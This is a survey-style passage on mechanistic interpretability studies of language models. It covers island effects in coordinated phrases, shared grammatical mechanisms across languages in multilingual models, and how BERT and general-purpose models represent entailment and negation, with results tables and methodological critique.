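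The term "island" comes from the idea that a filler moves from the gap to the front of the sentence but cannot easily leave certain phrases. Linguists at first assumed that a rule of grammar stopped it from leaving. Liu, Winckel and colleagues (2022), in *Structural, functional and processing perspectives on linguistic island effects*, prefer to call any unacceptable filler-gap dependency an island, whatever the cause, because people disagree about the cause.

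### A ban with exceptions

In 1967 the linguist John Robert Ross proposed the Coordinate Structure Constraint, which forbids moving a conjunct (one of the parts joined by "and"), or anything inside one, out of the coordination. The ban on moving whole conjuncts is uncontroversial. Questions like "Who did you invite Mark and?" seem to be impossible in every language, and Liu and colleagues point out that a coordination with only one conjunct left is no longer a coordination. Linguists disagree about the ban on moving something from inside a conjunct.

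Ross knew of exceptions, such as "Here's the whisky which I went to the store and bought". He suggested that they are not real coordinations, and that this one comes from the same underlying structure as "went to the store to buy". *Apparent Counterexamples to the Coordinate Structure Constraint* (Schmerling, 1972) showed that the two differ in meaning. Only "went to the store and bought whisky" implies that the person bought whisky.

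Schmerling nevertheless agreed that the "and" in the exceptions is not the "and" of logic. "I didn't go to the store or buy the whisky" denies two separate things, while "I didn't go to the store and buy the whisky" denies a single errand. Adding "both", as in "I both went to the store and bought the whisky", also removes the single-errand reading.

Other linguists think that whether a question is possible depends on how the conjuncts are related in meaning. Kehler (2002) argues in *Coherence, Reference, and the Theory of Grammar* that a question can ask about part of one conjunct if the two events form a natural sequence or one causes the other, but not if they are merely parallel. George Lakoff argued in 1986 that the conjuncts must belong to a familiar scenario, as Al-Khatib explains in *FrameNet for Modeling Extraction from Coordinate Structures*.

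If Ross was right, sentences should fall into two groups, those with a true coordination and those without, although rare words or odd events could still make the split less clear in people's ratings. If acceptability depends on meaning, it should rise gradually as the two parts become more closely connected.

### What people accept

Fergus, Belluck and colleagues (2025), in *Islands Result from Clash of Functions*, collected ratings for 46 such questions on a scale from 1 (completely unnatural) to 7 (perfectly natural). They recruited 442 participants, so that about 20 people judged each item in each task. The ratings spread along the scale instead of forming two groups.

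The more people regarded the joined phrase as one complex event, the better they rated the question, while their ratings of the plain statement did not change. Fergus and colleagues got the same result with a less direct measure, based on the contrast Schmerling had noticed. They asked how natural each statement sounded when negated with "and" and with "or". Phrases that sounded relatively good with "and", such as "didn't wake up and think of a great solution", also made better questions. The two measures correlated at 0.77.

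The proposed explanation is that a question puts one thing in the foreground, which clashes with the "and" of logic because that "and" presents two things as equally important. There is no clash when the sentence describes a single event with one main part. But questions were also rated better when the first verb had no object, as in "woke up", and whether the verb had an object was closely correlated with the other measures. A last experiment therefore kept the wording of each question the same and changed what came before it. Ratings were about 0.5 points higher after a negated statement with "and", which encourages the one-event reading. Printing the part to be questioned in capitals added another 0.44 points.

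The second increase is more convincing because only the capitals differed. The first came from comparing questions that followed a statement with questions that followed nothing, and any statement containing the same words might have made the questions easier to accept.

### Models and the human ratings

Boguraev and Mahowald turned these questions into embedded ones, so that "What did she bake cookies and win?" became "I know what she baked cookies and won". This let them pair each sentence with one that had "that" in place of "what". They kept the 33 phrases that fit this format and assumed that the ratings of the original questions still applied.

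They used a licensing score to measure how strongly a model links "what" to the gap. The score is based on surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. After "I know what she looked down and saw", an object such as "it" should be more surprising than after "I know that she looked down and saw", and a full stop should be less surprising. If "what" raises the surprisal of "it" by 3 and lowers that of the full stop by 2, the score is 5. In an island, the score should be near zero.

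The 25 models came from five families (OLMo 2, Qwen2, Gemma 2, GPT-2 and Pythia) and had between 70 million and 9 billion parameters. With 400 sentence pairs for each phrase, the correlation between a model's licensing scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. A model's scores therefore accounted for between about 29% and 64% of the variation in the ratings. These are some of the phrases on which people and models broadly agreed:

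| Phrase | Human rating | GPT-2 | Pythia 410M | Qwen2 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| ran out and got | 5.89 | 2.99 | 5.48 | 4.69 |
| sat back and enjoyed | 5.00 | 5.99 | 4.28 | 3.80 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

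The models separate good phrases from bad ones more reliably than they rank the good ones. For example, GPT-2 gives "sat back and enjoyed" twice the score of "ran out and got", although people preferred "ran out and got".

These models had no built-in rule against forming questions out of coordinated phrases, so they learned both the island and its exceptions from text, though from more of it than a child hears. Yang and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two more kinds of island under a strict test. Pretrained models have also failed on a different exception to Ross's constraint, in which one filler goes with a gap in each conjunct ("What did Peter buy last week and throw away yesterday?").

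### The ordinary mechanism, open or blocked

A model could accept "what she looked down and saw" because it uses its usual mechanism for gaps, or because it has learned such phrases as a special pattern. To find out which, Boguraev and Mahowald used the transfer method of Boguraev and colleagues on the three models in the table. They used DAS to learn directions from simple pairs such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got the", then tested those directions on all 33 joined phrases.

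They looked for directions in the output of each whole layer, the output of the attention heads, and the activations inside the MLP blocks. As a control, they trained a second direction on the same sentences with the correct answers swapped, and subtracted its odds score. All three contained directions with strong effects on simple questions. Attention had its effect just before the MLP blocks did, which fits the sequence Kumon and Yanaka found.

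The directions transferred well to phrases with high licensing scores and poorly to phrases with low ones. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that joined phrases use the ordinary mechanism and that islands block it to varying degrees.

Part of this correlation follows from how the two scores are defined. If an intervention made a sentence with "that" behave exactly like its partner with "what", its odds score, before subtracting the control, would equal the licensing score. Even a perfect intervention would therefore score low on an island, because the two sentences already behave similarly. The intervention's success on acceptable phrases is more informative. If the model had learned "looked down and saw" as a special pattern, a direction taken from "what she got" should have had little effect on that phrase.

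The case for blocking also rests on the fact that these models read from left to right. "I know what she looked down and saw" and "I know what she baked cookies and won" are identical up to and including the word "she", so the activations up to that point are identical too. The signal that there is a filler must be equally present in both, and something in the later words determines whether it affects the prediction at the end.

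### What opens the drawbridge

To find what separates acceptable joined phrases from unacceptable ones, Boguraev and Mahowald trained new directions on pairs of sentences that both contained "what" but had different joined phrases. They chose eight phrases that people and models accepted and eight that both rejected. In each run they trained on six of each kind and tested on the rest. Copying the value from an acceptable phrase into an unacceptable one made the model expect a gap there. They call this mechanism a drawbridge, which lowers when the model expects a gap. They didn't try to raise it, because DAS would need a correct continuation of "I saw what she baked cookies and won" to learn from, and there isn't one.

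Phrases of middling acceptability tended to fall in order between the extremes, so the direction seems to do more than sort phrases into two classes. The positions of all 33 phrases along it correlated strongly with the licensing scores, and also with the human ratings.

Boguraev and Mahowald had expected the effect to appear mainly at the second verb, where it becomes clear whether the question works, but it began at the first. In GPT-2 it was strong from the first verb phrase onwards, while in Pythia and Qwen2 it was weak until the final position. The first verb phrase is in fact enough to predict whether the question will work. A simple classifier given only standard word vectors for the first verb sorted the 16 phrases with 75% accuracy, and it made no mistakes when given the whole first verb phrase.

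The reason may be that, of the 16 phrases, the eight acceptable ones all have a first verb without an object ("looked down", "went home", "woke up"), while the eight unacceptable ones all have a first verb with an object ("baked cookies", "played soccer"). A direction that recorded only whether the first verb had an object would separate the two groups perfectly. It would also follow the human ratings to some extent, since Fergus and colleagues found that objects matter to people too. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

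Schmerling's examples could help test what the direction encodes. "Who did Lizzie take an axe and whack to death?" is acceptable even though "take" has an object, and "These are the languages that Betty is smart and speaks" is unacceptable even though the first conjunct has no object. If the direction separated such sentences as people do, it would have to encode more than the presence of an object.

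### A conjecture about "and"

So far the experiments have tested existing ideas. Their results favour a single mechanism for gaps over a separate pattern for each phrase, and show that a graded island can arise in a system with no explicit ban. They do not distinguish between explanations based on Kehler's relations, single events and the effect of objects, because all three make similar predictions for the phrases tested.

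The last experiment was meant to generate a new hypothesis. Boguraev and Mahowald ran 100,000 random eight-token pieces of text from Project Gutenberg books through GPT-2. They then measured how far each piece lay along the drawbridge direction in layer 6, at the position where "and" stood in the original sentences. They had not chosen the text for islands or questions, so the pieces at the two ends of the direction might show what it encodes.

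Pieces such as "crept up and stolen" and "men look up and see" were at the acceptable end, while "meat and bread" and "books and papers" were at the other. Pieces with a different word in place of "and" were more surprising. "To", as in "sat down to make", was at the acceptable end, along with "for" and "just", while "or", "nor" and commas in lists were at the other.

Boguraev and Mahowald propose that "and" is represented in two ways. In phrases that allow questions, it resembles words that relate one event to another, like the "to" that expresses purpose. In phrases that resist questions, known as islands, it works like the logical "and". Ross and Schmerling had similar ideas earlier, but Ross treated the difference as an all-or-nothing distinction in sentence structure, whereas Boguraev and Mahowald treat it as a matter of degree in the meaning of "and".

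The full lists fit this less neatly. Near the top of the acceptable end are "walking back and forth", "in and out", "to and fro" and "up and down", where "and" doesn't relate events. Like the training phrases "looked down", "came back" and "ran out", these contain directional words such as "down" and "back". At the other end, "and" usually follows a noun, as in "baked cookies and". The direction may partly reflect what kind of word comes just before "and".

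A difference in a transformer's activation at "and" also doesn't show that the word itself has different meanings. That activation contains information from all the earlier words, so it would differ between "looked down and" and "baked cookies and" even if "and" had a single meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice held that "and" does have a single meaning, and that listeners infer any further relation between the events. Schmerling replied that inference alone cannot explain why the sentences also differ in grammar, for instance in whether they allow "both". The corpus experiment does not bear on that argument, because a model that inferred the relation could also store it in the activation at "and".

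### The experiment on people

Boguraev and Mahowald suggest testing the conjecture with priming, in which one sentence affects how people process the next. If the "and" in "went out and got" is close to the "to" in "riding up to him", reading one should make the other easier to process. The effect should be weaker for "drank whiskey and ate". They did not run this experiment, and nobody appears to have published one since.

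The closest evidence from people comes from the negation task of Fergus and colleagues, which predates the conjecture. It supports a graded difference between logical and other uses of "and", but it does not test the resemblance to "to" and "for", which is the newest part of the proposal.

A priming study would also need a condition that separates the effect of the linking word from the effect of the events. People might read "went out and got" faster after "sat down to make" because both describe one action leading to another. The separate sentences "She sat down. She made a basket" describe the same sequence without a linking word. If they sped up reading just as much, the effect would come from the relation between the events, and there would be no reason to assume two kinds of "and".

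## Whether different languages share grammatical mechanisms in one model

Many languages make the verb agree with its subject. An English speaker says "The men near the table are", and an Italian speaker says "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola sono". Linguists attribute such parallels to innate constraints on grammar or to the demands of communication, and many have supposed that a bilingual uses the same mental mechanism for both sentences. But a bilingual could also have separate mechanisms for English and Italian that do the same job, just as a model could have separate mechanisms for questions and clefts.

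### Priming between languages

The most direct test of shared grammar in people would be to copy whatever represents "plural" when someone hears Italian into their processing of an English sentence. Nobody can do that, so psychologists use priming. In *Is Syntax Separate or Shared Between Languages?* (2004), Hartsuiker, Pickering and Veltkamp had Spanish–English bilinguals describe cards to each other. People who had just heard a passive sentence in Spanish were considerably more likely to use a passive for the next card in English. The researchers proposed that the verbs of both languages connect to a single mental entry for the passive.

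Priming would also occur if each language had its own entry for a structure and the two entries were linked, as van Gompel and Arai (2017) explain in *Structural priming in bilinguals*. Priming should then be weaker between languages than within one, because activation has to cross an extra link. Experiments with Swedish–English bilinguals and with speakers of Dutch, English and French found that priming was equally strong between languages and within one. When the structures match only partly, for example because the word order differs, the results are less consistent, and van Gompel and Arai suggest that such structures may be linked rather than shared.

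Ahn and Ferreira (2023), in *Shared vs separate structural representations*, point out that participants in these experiments keep switching language, which could keep both languages active and hide a difference. They had Korean–English bilinguals complete a block of sentences in one language before starting the next block. English sentences affected the word order of later English sentences, but Korean sentences did not affect that of later English ones. Ahn and Ferreira lean towards separate but linked structures. However, Korean sentences did not prime Korean either, so the lack of priming from Korean to English is weak evidence about how the two languages connect.

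Languages may also share grammatical mechanisms to varying degrees. Garcia, Roeser and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing apart the impact of different forms of overlap*, primed English passives with Tagalog and Indonesian sentences. Priming was stronger when the two sentences shared more structure, and strongest when their constituents were in the same order.

### Fifteen languages in four models

In a language model, unlike in a person, researchers can copy part of the internal state from one sentence into another. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used DAS to learn a direction from sentences in one language and applied it to sentences in another. They tested two models designed to be multilingual, mGPT and tiny-aya-base, and two general Llama 3.2 models. The four models have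 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The study covers fifteen languages, but not every language has every construction. Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number.

| Construction | Pair of sentences | Answers | New answers | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | The man / The men near the cabinet | is / are | has / have | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | James / Mary lied because | he / she | none | 13 |
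| Object gap | I know that / what she saw | the / full stop | a / comma | 7 |

Boguraev and colleagues used three controls. The first, like the arbitrary task in CausalGym, replaced the correct answers with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". The second applied each direction to the other two constructions, for example testing a direction for number on pronouns. A good direction should have little effect in either control. The third kept the sentences but used new answers that also fit the grammar, and here a good direction should still work. If a direction learned from "is" and "are" also controls "has" and "have", it is not tied to those two particular words. For pronouns, the researchers could not find suitable new answers in every language.

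Directions transferred between languages in all three constructions. Their effect was significantly stronger than in the first two controls at every sentence position and in all four models. For these comparisons, the researchers divided each direction's odds score in the new language by its score in its own language.

### Similar languages and related languages

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues measured this with lang2vec, a database that describes each language by a list of syntactic features, and calculated a typological distance for each pair of languages. (Typology classifies languages by their structure, not by their ancestry.) They then used a regression to estimate how the odds score changes when the distance increases by one standard deviation. These are the coefficients, with the word where they intervened:

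| Construction | Early in the sentence | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | "The man": −0.58 | "near": −0.56 | "the cabinet": −0.43 |
| Pronoun gender | "James": −0.46 | "lied": −0.32 | "because": −0.50 |
| Object gap | "what": −0.54 | "she": −0.78 | "saw": −1.04 |

All nine are significant. With natural logarithms, they mean that a one-standard-deviation increase in distance divides the effect on the odds by 1.4 to 2.8.

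The regression covers every pair of training and test languages. If that includes each language paired with itself, at a distance of zero, then part of the coefficient reflects only that a direction works best in the language it came from. This would matter most for object gaps, where scores were much higher within a language than between languages. The largest coefficient, at "saw", comes from only five languages, because German and Dutch are excluded for putting the verb at the end. Five of its 25 pairs would therefore be a language paired with itself. The regression also assumes that distance has the same effect in every language and model, which may make the results look more certain than they are.

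Language family was a poorer guide to transfer. Boguraev and colleagues arranged the languages by their patterns of transfer and measured how well languages clustered within families such as Romance and Slavic, on a scale from −1 to 1. Most scores were close to zero, and the highest was 0.54. Transfer within a family was significantly stronger than transfer in general for some positions and models in the two agreement tasks, but never for object gaps.

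They expected smaller models to share more because these have less room for separate mechanisms, but model size had no significant effect of its own. At three of the nine positions, distance mattered slightly more in larger models. With only four models of such similar size, this was a weak test of whether size matters.

### Translation or grammar

The sentences in different languages follow the same templates almost word for word, so a direction learned from them might encode pairs of translations, such as "are" and "sono", rather than syntax. Boguraev and colleagues raise this possibility and give two arguments against it.

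The directions also worked with the new answers. The evidence is good for number agreement, because transfer to "has" and "have" and their equivalents was significantly above both controls. For object gaps, transfer was consistently above the random-answer control, but mostly not significantly. The researchers attribute this to the small number of languages and to the high scores within each language, which make the normalised transfer scores look low. There is no such test for pronoun gender.

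Their other argument, that a direction encoding translations should work equally well for all languages whereas transfer was stronger between similar ones, is less convincing. Languages with similar grammar also tend to have more similar words, as Boguraev and colleagues' figures on cognates show, so a model may match "are" more easily with its German equivalent than with its Farsi one.

A direction could also transfer because it encodes meaning rather than grammar. "Mary" calls for "she" because Mary is a woman, and the Chinese sentences use titles equivalent to "Mr" and "Mrs", although Chinese nouns have no grammatical gender. A model that had only learned to record a person's sex could pass the gender test in every language. This matters because only the gender test includes languages from outside the Indo-European family. The same doubt applies to number, since "the men" is plural in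 meaning as well as in grammar. Words like "trousers" would help separate meaning from grammar, because a single pair takes a plural verb in English, while the German "Hose" takes a singular one. The objection applies less to object gaps, because whether a sentence has a filler does not depend on the people or things it describes.

### Sparse features in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sentences in 23 languages from a grammatically annotated collection instead of matched templates. They trained a probe for each grammatical property in each language. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. For each probe, they found the 32 features that most influenced its output and compared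 these features across languages.

For some properties, the languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Deleting all the features that mattered in at least two languages lowered the average performance of the probes for Llama-3-8B to 61%, close to chance. Deleting only the quarter of them that mattered in the most languages lowered it to 64%, so a small set of very general features accounted for most of the drop.

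These figures describe only what the probes rely on, so Brinkmann and colleagues also tested what the model uses by changing single features while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the intended property, for instance turning a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, and rarely affected other properties. But for some properties a single feature was often not enough, and the researchers had to set features to values far outside their normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. They had also trained the autoencoders mostly on English text. They checked that the autoencoders could reconstruct other languages, but the autoencoders may still have learned few features specific to those languages, which could exaggerate the overlap. Features can also differ from one training run to the next, as a later section discusses.

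Both studies found that models represent number and gender in a form that works across languages, and they complement each other because their weaknesses differ. Brinkmann and colleagues did not depend on translated sentences, and their evidence on gender includes languages in which every noun has a gender, so it cannot all come from a person's sex. Boguraev and colleagues measured the effect on the model's own predictions and did not need an autoencoder. Only they tested filler-gap dependencies and whether sharing decreases with typological distance.

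### Shares of the training data

Languages with similar grammar may also have similar amounts of training text. Boguraev and colleagues checked this only in mGPT, the one model whose training data is open, using the number of web documents in each language. Languages that provided a lot of transfer also received a lot, and the researchers call these languages hubs. This differs from the earlier study of English, in which frequent constructions tended to provide transfer and rare ones tended to receive it.

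Languages that were more similar on average to the others tended to act more strongly as hubs, with correlations of 0.59 for grammatical number, 0.85 for gender and 0.75 for object gaps. The correlation between acting as a hub and the number of documents was weaker for grammatical number (0.23) and object gaps (0.20), but was 0.72 for gender. With at most 13 languages, these correlations cannot rule out an effect of training data, least of all for gender.

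Experiments that control the training data are more informative. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on five languages and varied the share of English from 20% to 90%. In every 12-layer model, features in the middle layers were active across languages, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one. A model trained on four languages without English showed the same pattern. Sharing therefore does not require a dominant language, although this measure did not separate grammatical features from other kinds.

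The effect of language similarity also remains when the amount of training data is equal. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) showed that a sentence structure in one language can make a transformer more likely to predict the same structure in another. This priming was less robust between English and Polish or Greek than between English and Dutch or Spanish, perhaps because the models had seen less Polish and Greek. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, trained small bilingual models on the same amount of text for each of these four pairs, and priming was still less robust for Polish and Greek.

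### Shared vocabulary

Shared vocabulary is harder to rule out. Related languages share many tokens, either because they have words in common or because they use the same letters, and a model stores one vector for each token, whichever language it appears in. Boguraev and colleagues found that token overlap, cognate overlap and overlap in grammatical features were correlated across the languages they studied, and they did not have enough data to estimate the effect of each.

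Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, changed the vocabulary without changing the languages. They gave tokens a new identity whenever they occurred in the second language, so that the model treated the same string as two unrelated tokens. They trained English–Spanish models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on the same task in Spanish. The model with the usual shared tokens scored 74.6%, while the model without them scored 42.7%. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%.

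Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, applied this method to number agreement. They first trained a small model on text in one language, with or without sentences like "Dogs on the donkey play", which show that the verb agrees with the subject, not the nearest noun. They then trained it on English text with such sentences removed. If the model still learned the right rule for English, the evidence must have come from the first language.

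The table shows how many percentage points the extra evidence added to accuracy on English:

| First language | All common tokens shared | 1,000 tokens shared | No tokens shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +5.45 | +5.76 | +0.79 |
| German | +1.68 | +2.69 | +0.77 |
| Russian | +1.04 | +1.64 | +0.14 |
| Japanese | +0.53 | +0.13 | −0.26 |

When the languages shared tokens, the gains were larger for more grammatically similar languages. The benefit nearly disappeared without shared tokens, even from English to English, where the grammar is identical. Similar grammar was therefore not sufficient for transfer in this model. However, the gains were small even with shared tokens, and Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the model's transformer layers during the second stage, so a larger model that learns all its languages together may behave differently.

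Boguraev and colleagues argue that shared vocabulary cannot be the full explanation because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts. But such languages can still share vocabulary. Kallini and colleagues note that Chinese and Arabic text contains English words, and in the experiment with English as both languages, sharing 1,000 tokens worked as well as sharing the whole vocabulary. Greek is better evidence for Boguraev and colleagues' view because it shares almost no tokens with English, yet Arnett and colleagues found significant priming from each language to the other in models trained on the two together.

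A shared mechanism would be just as real if shared vocabulary helped it form. A few common words may lead a model to use the same mechanism for two languages, which then also works for words they do not share. The cause of the gradient remains uncertain. Transfer may be stronger between Italian and Spanish than between Italian and Farsi because Italian and Spanish have more similar grammars, more similar words, or both. Applying DAS to models with and without shared tokens, for the same pairs of languages, would help separate these explanations.

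### A prediction for bilinguals

Boguraev and colleagues suggest testing whether pairs of languages with more transfer in models also show stronger priming in people. Garcia and colleagues' results make this plausible, but a positive result would not settle whether bilinguals have one structure or two linked ones. Partial transfer in a model could likewise come from one mechanism that varies slightly between languages or from two that overlap.

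Such a study would also have to vary which language people respond in. Psychologists generally think priming is stronger from a person's first language to their second than the other way round, but in most of the experiments the second language was English. Arnett and colleagues reversed the order in which their models learned the languages and found stronger priming whenever English was the target, whether the models learned it first or second. They suggest that English's relatively fixed word order may be the reason. If the same is true of people, comparing Dutch–English with Korean–English bilinguals in English alone would show only part of the pattern.

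## Theories of entailment, negation and the word "any"

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Some dogs slept" entails "Some animals slept", because every dog is an animal. The word "no" reverses the entailment. "No animals slept" entails "No dogs slept", but not vice versa, since a cat might have slept.

Linguists call a position's effect on entailment its monotonicity. The position after "some" is upward monotone, which means that a true sentence stays true when a more general word replaces the one there. The position after "no" is downward monotone, which means that a true sentence stays true when a more specific word replaces the one there. "Not", "rarely" and "if" also create downward monotone positions. Some positions are neither, such as the one after "exactly three". "Exactly three dogs slept" does not entail "Exactly three animals slept",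 nor does the second sentence entail the first.

Monotonicity is central to natural logic, a theory of how to work out whether one sentence entails another, and to a theory of where words such as "any" and "ever" may appear. Researchers have looked for signs of both theories inside neural networks.

### Natural logic as a procedure

Natural logic draws conclusions directly from the words in sentences, without first translating them into formulas as classical logic does. Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning's version lines up two sentences, finds the relation between the words that differ, and adjusts that relation for the context. For example, holding flowers entails holding plants, because "flowers" is more specific than "plants". The word "not" reverses this relation, so "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers".

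A network could judge such pairs correctly without this procedure by memorising one answer for "plants" and "flowers" with "not" and another without it. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested whether BERT had learned something more general. They built 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, 1,202 of them with "not".

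After training on a standard collection of inference examples, BERT got 94.4% of the sentence pairs without "not" right, but only 2.2% of the pairs with it. It compared the nouns correctly but ignored the negation. Training did little to discourage this, since only 38 examples in the collection had negation in both sentences.

Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT further on pairs with "not" and tested it on nouns left out of that training. BERT scored 90.0%, but a simple baseline that ignores word order scored 95.5%. All the test pairs contained "not", so a model could have passed by reversing its answer every time. BERT probably did not do this, because its accuracy on ordinary inference examples hardly changed, while the baseline's fell from 78.9% to 65.9%. But the test scores alone could not show which procedure BERT used.

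### Searching for the relation between two words

The causal model that Geiger and colleagues tested has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two nouns. The model reverses this relation only if the sentences contain "not". Suppose the base is the pair about plants and flowers, and the source is "A pug is running" and "A dog is running". The second noun is more specific than the first in the base and more general in the source. If some activation holds this relation, copying it from the source into the base should change BERT's answer from "entails" to "does not entail", while copying it from a source with the same relation as the base should leave the answer unchanged.

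Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places where BERT might store the relation: its 12 layers at each of the two nouns and at the special token from which BERT computes its answer. Probes could read the relation at 34 of them, so the probes hardly narrowed the search. Based on a random sample of interchanges, the researchers chose the third layer at the second noun and ran about 7 million interchanges there, one for every pair of examples.

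Many of these interchanges did not have the predicted effect. The researchers therefore looked for groups of examples within which every interchange did. The four largest they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The largest contains less than 4% of the data, but all of its roughly 9,500 interchanges had to give the predicted answer. If interchanges had random effects, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth.

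Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "partially embeds" the theory. They pointed out that BERT might follow it more widely than they could show, because they had searched only one place thoroughly. BERT might store the relation in different places for different sentences, or in only part of an activation.

### A tree of relations

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested a much larger piece of natural logic. Their sentences combined "every", "some", "no" and "not every" with negation, adjectives and adverbs. The causal model was a tree that compared corresponding words, then phrases, then whole sentences. On the hardest version of the task, BERT reached 88.5%, while an LSTM reached 46.3%.

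"Every baker eats some bread" entails "Every sad baker eats some bread", because the position after "every" is downward monotone. If an interchange replaces the relation between "baker" and "sad baker" with the relation between "sad baker" and "baker", the network's answer should become "neutral", meaning that the second sentence may or may not be true.

The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran up to a million interchanges for each combination of a step in the tree and a place in the network. For almost every step, they found a substantial group of examples within which BERT behaved as the theory predicted. The groups were much smaller in the LSTM. For the relation between the noun phrases in object position, the best place was the fourth layer at the first sentence's adjective. Probes found the same relation nearly everywhere, but interchanges had little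 effect in most of those places.

The result was also partial because Geiger and colleagues tested each step of the tree separately, so they did not show that BERT passes the result of one step to the next. BERT's training included the correct relation for every pair of corresponding phrases, not just for whole sentences, and without these phrase labels its accuracy was only 54.5%. The experiment therefore shows that BERT can learn the intermediate steps of natural logic when trained on labels for them, but not that it discovers them from whole-sentence examples of entailment. The LSTM was trained with the same labels and still failed, so the labels alone do not explain BERT's success.

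The later DAS experiment, described in the first section, used a task modelled on the one from 2020. Geiger and colleagues got a perfect score on this later task, so the groups in the 2020 experiment may have been small partly because it swapped whole activations. But the subspace in the DAS experiment held the two words separately. The relation between the words was the theory's only intermediate step, so even a perfect score did not show that the network computed that relation.

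### Negation in general-purpose models

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) also studies negation, using two general-purpose language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, without further training. Each prompt contained one or three assumptions and a claim, and the model had to answer "true", "false" or "cannot be determined". For example, if the assumption is "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" is false, while the truth of "John visited PlaceB" cannot be determined.

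Their hypothesis is that a model works out whether an assumption describes the same event as the claim, and whether the two agree in polarity. (Polarity here means whether a sentence affirms an event or denies it.) Let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negative one, and let m be 1 if the events match and 0 if they do not. The answer then depends on

r = m × p(assumption) × p(claim)

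where +1 means "true", −1 means "false" and 0 means "cannot be determined". With a matching event and two negative sentences, r is 1 × (−1) × (−1) = +1, so the claim is true. The product of the two polarities is the relative polarity.

Many models of this size cannot do the task. Only three of the seven that Doan and colleagues tried scored above 85% on every part, and Llama 3.1 8B answered "true" almost every time. Qwen3-8B chose the right answer for 98.9% of prompts with three assumptions, and Phi-4 Mini for 89.4%. In Qwen3-8B, adding or removing "not" in the matching assumption shifted the model's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant assumption.

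An intervention could have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. A subspace that seems to hold relative polarity might hold the polarity of just one sentence, or the source's finished answer. Doan and colleagues used DAS with sources that separate these possibilities. For example, reversing the polarity of both sentences changes the polarity of the claim but not the relative polarity or the answer. Copying the claim's polarity from such a source should therefore reverse the base's answer, while copying the relative polarity should not. The table shows the lowest accuracy across these controls, in percent, at the best layer:

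| Variable | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, at the answer | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption | 70.2 | 15.3 | 68.3 | 41.7 |
| Polarity of the claim | 88.1 | 13.3 | 77.0 | 52.4 |
| Whether the events match | 90.7 | 62.9 | 88.4 | 68.9 |
| Relative polarity | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

The models seem to have each sentence's polarity available at the end of the claim, and to rely later on whether the polarities are the same. But the scores for relative polarity don't establish this, as Doan and colleagues acknowledge, because a subspace that held only the model's decision would pass the same controls. When the events match, equal polarities always mean "true" and different ones always mean "false".

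### Do the two parts combine?

A better test of the hypothesis starts from a prompt in which no event matches, so the right answer is "cannot be determined". Doan and colleagues copied the matching variable from one source and the relative polarity from another. The answer for the second source was also "cannot be determined", so they could not have copied a "true" or "false" answer from it. In Qwen3-8B, the two changes together produced the predicted answer in 92.3% of cases when it was "false" and 98.5% when it was "true", compared with 62.8% and 92.3% in Phi-4 Mini. Neither change alone succeeded in more than 12.5% of cases.

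In another test, the events matched in the base but not in the source, and the researchers copied only the relative polarity. When the source had the opposite relative polarity, the answer reversed more than 99% of the time, as predicted. When it had the same relative polarity, the answer should have stayed the same but did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases.

The way DAS was trained may explain this. In training, sources without a matching event always had the opposite relative polarity, so the search could have learned to reverse the answer whenever the source had no matching event. The models may also represent relative polarity differently, or not at all, when no event matches, because the answer is then "cannot be determined" whatever the relative polarity.

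The subspaces also worked on sentences unlike those used to find them. DAS found the subspace for relative polarity using sentences with "did not", but it also worked at least 98% of the time with "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". On 620 examples from MNLI, a collection of more natural sentences, copying relative polarity kept or reversed the preference between "true" and "false" as predicted in 84% to 95% of cases. It rarely switched the answer between "cannot be determined" and one of the other two, whereas copying the matching variable did so in 64% to 89% of cases. This is good evidence that the models treat relevance and agreement at least partly separately.

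These results strengthen one part of the earlier verdict. BERT needed extra training before it took "not" into account in noun substitutions, while these models had a usable treatment of negation already, and it worked across most of the test examples. (The percentages are not comparable with the group sizes from 2020, which required every interchange within a group to succeed.)

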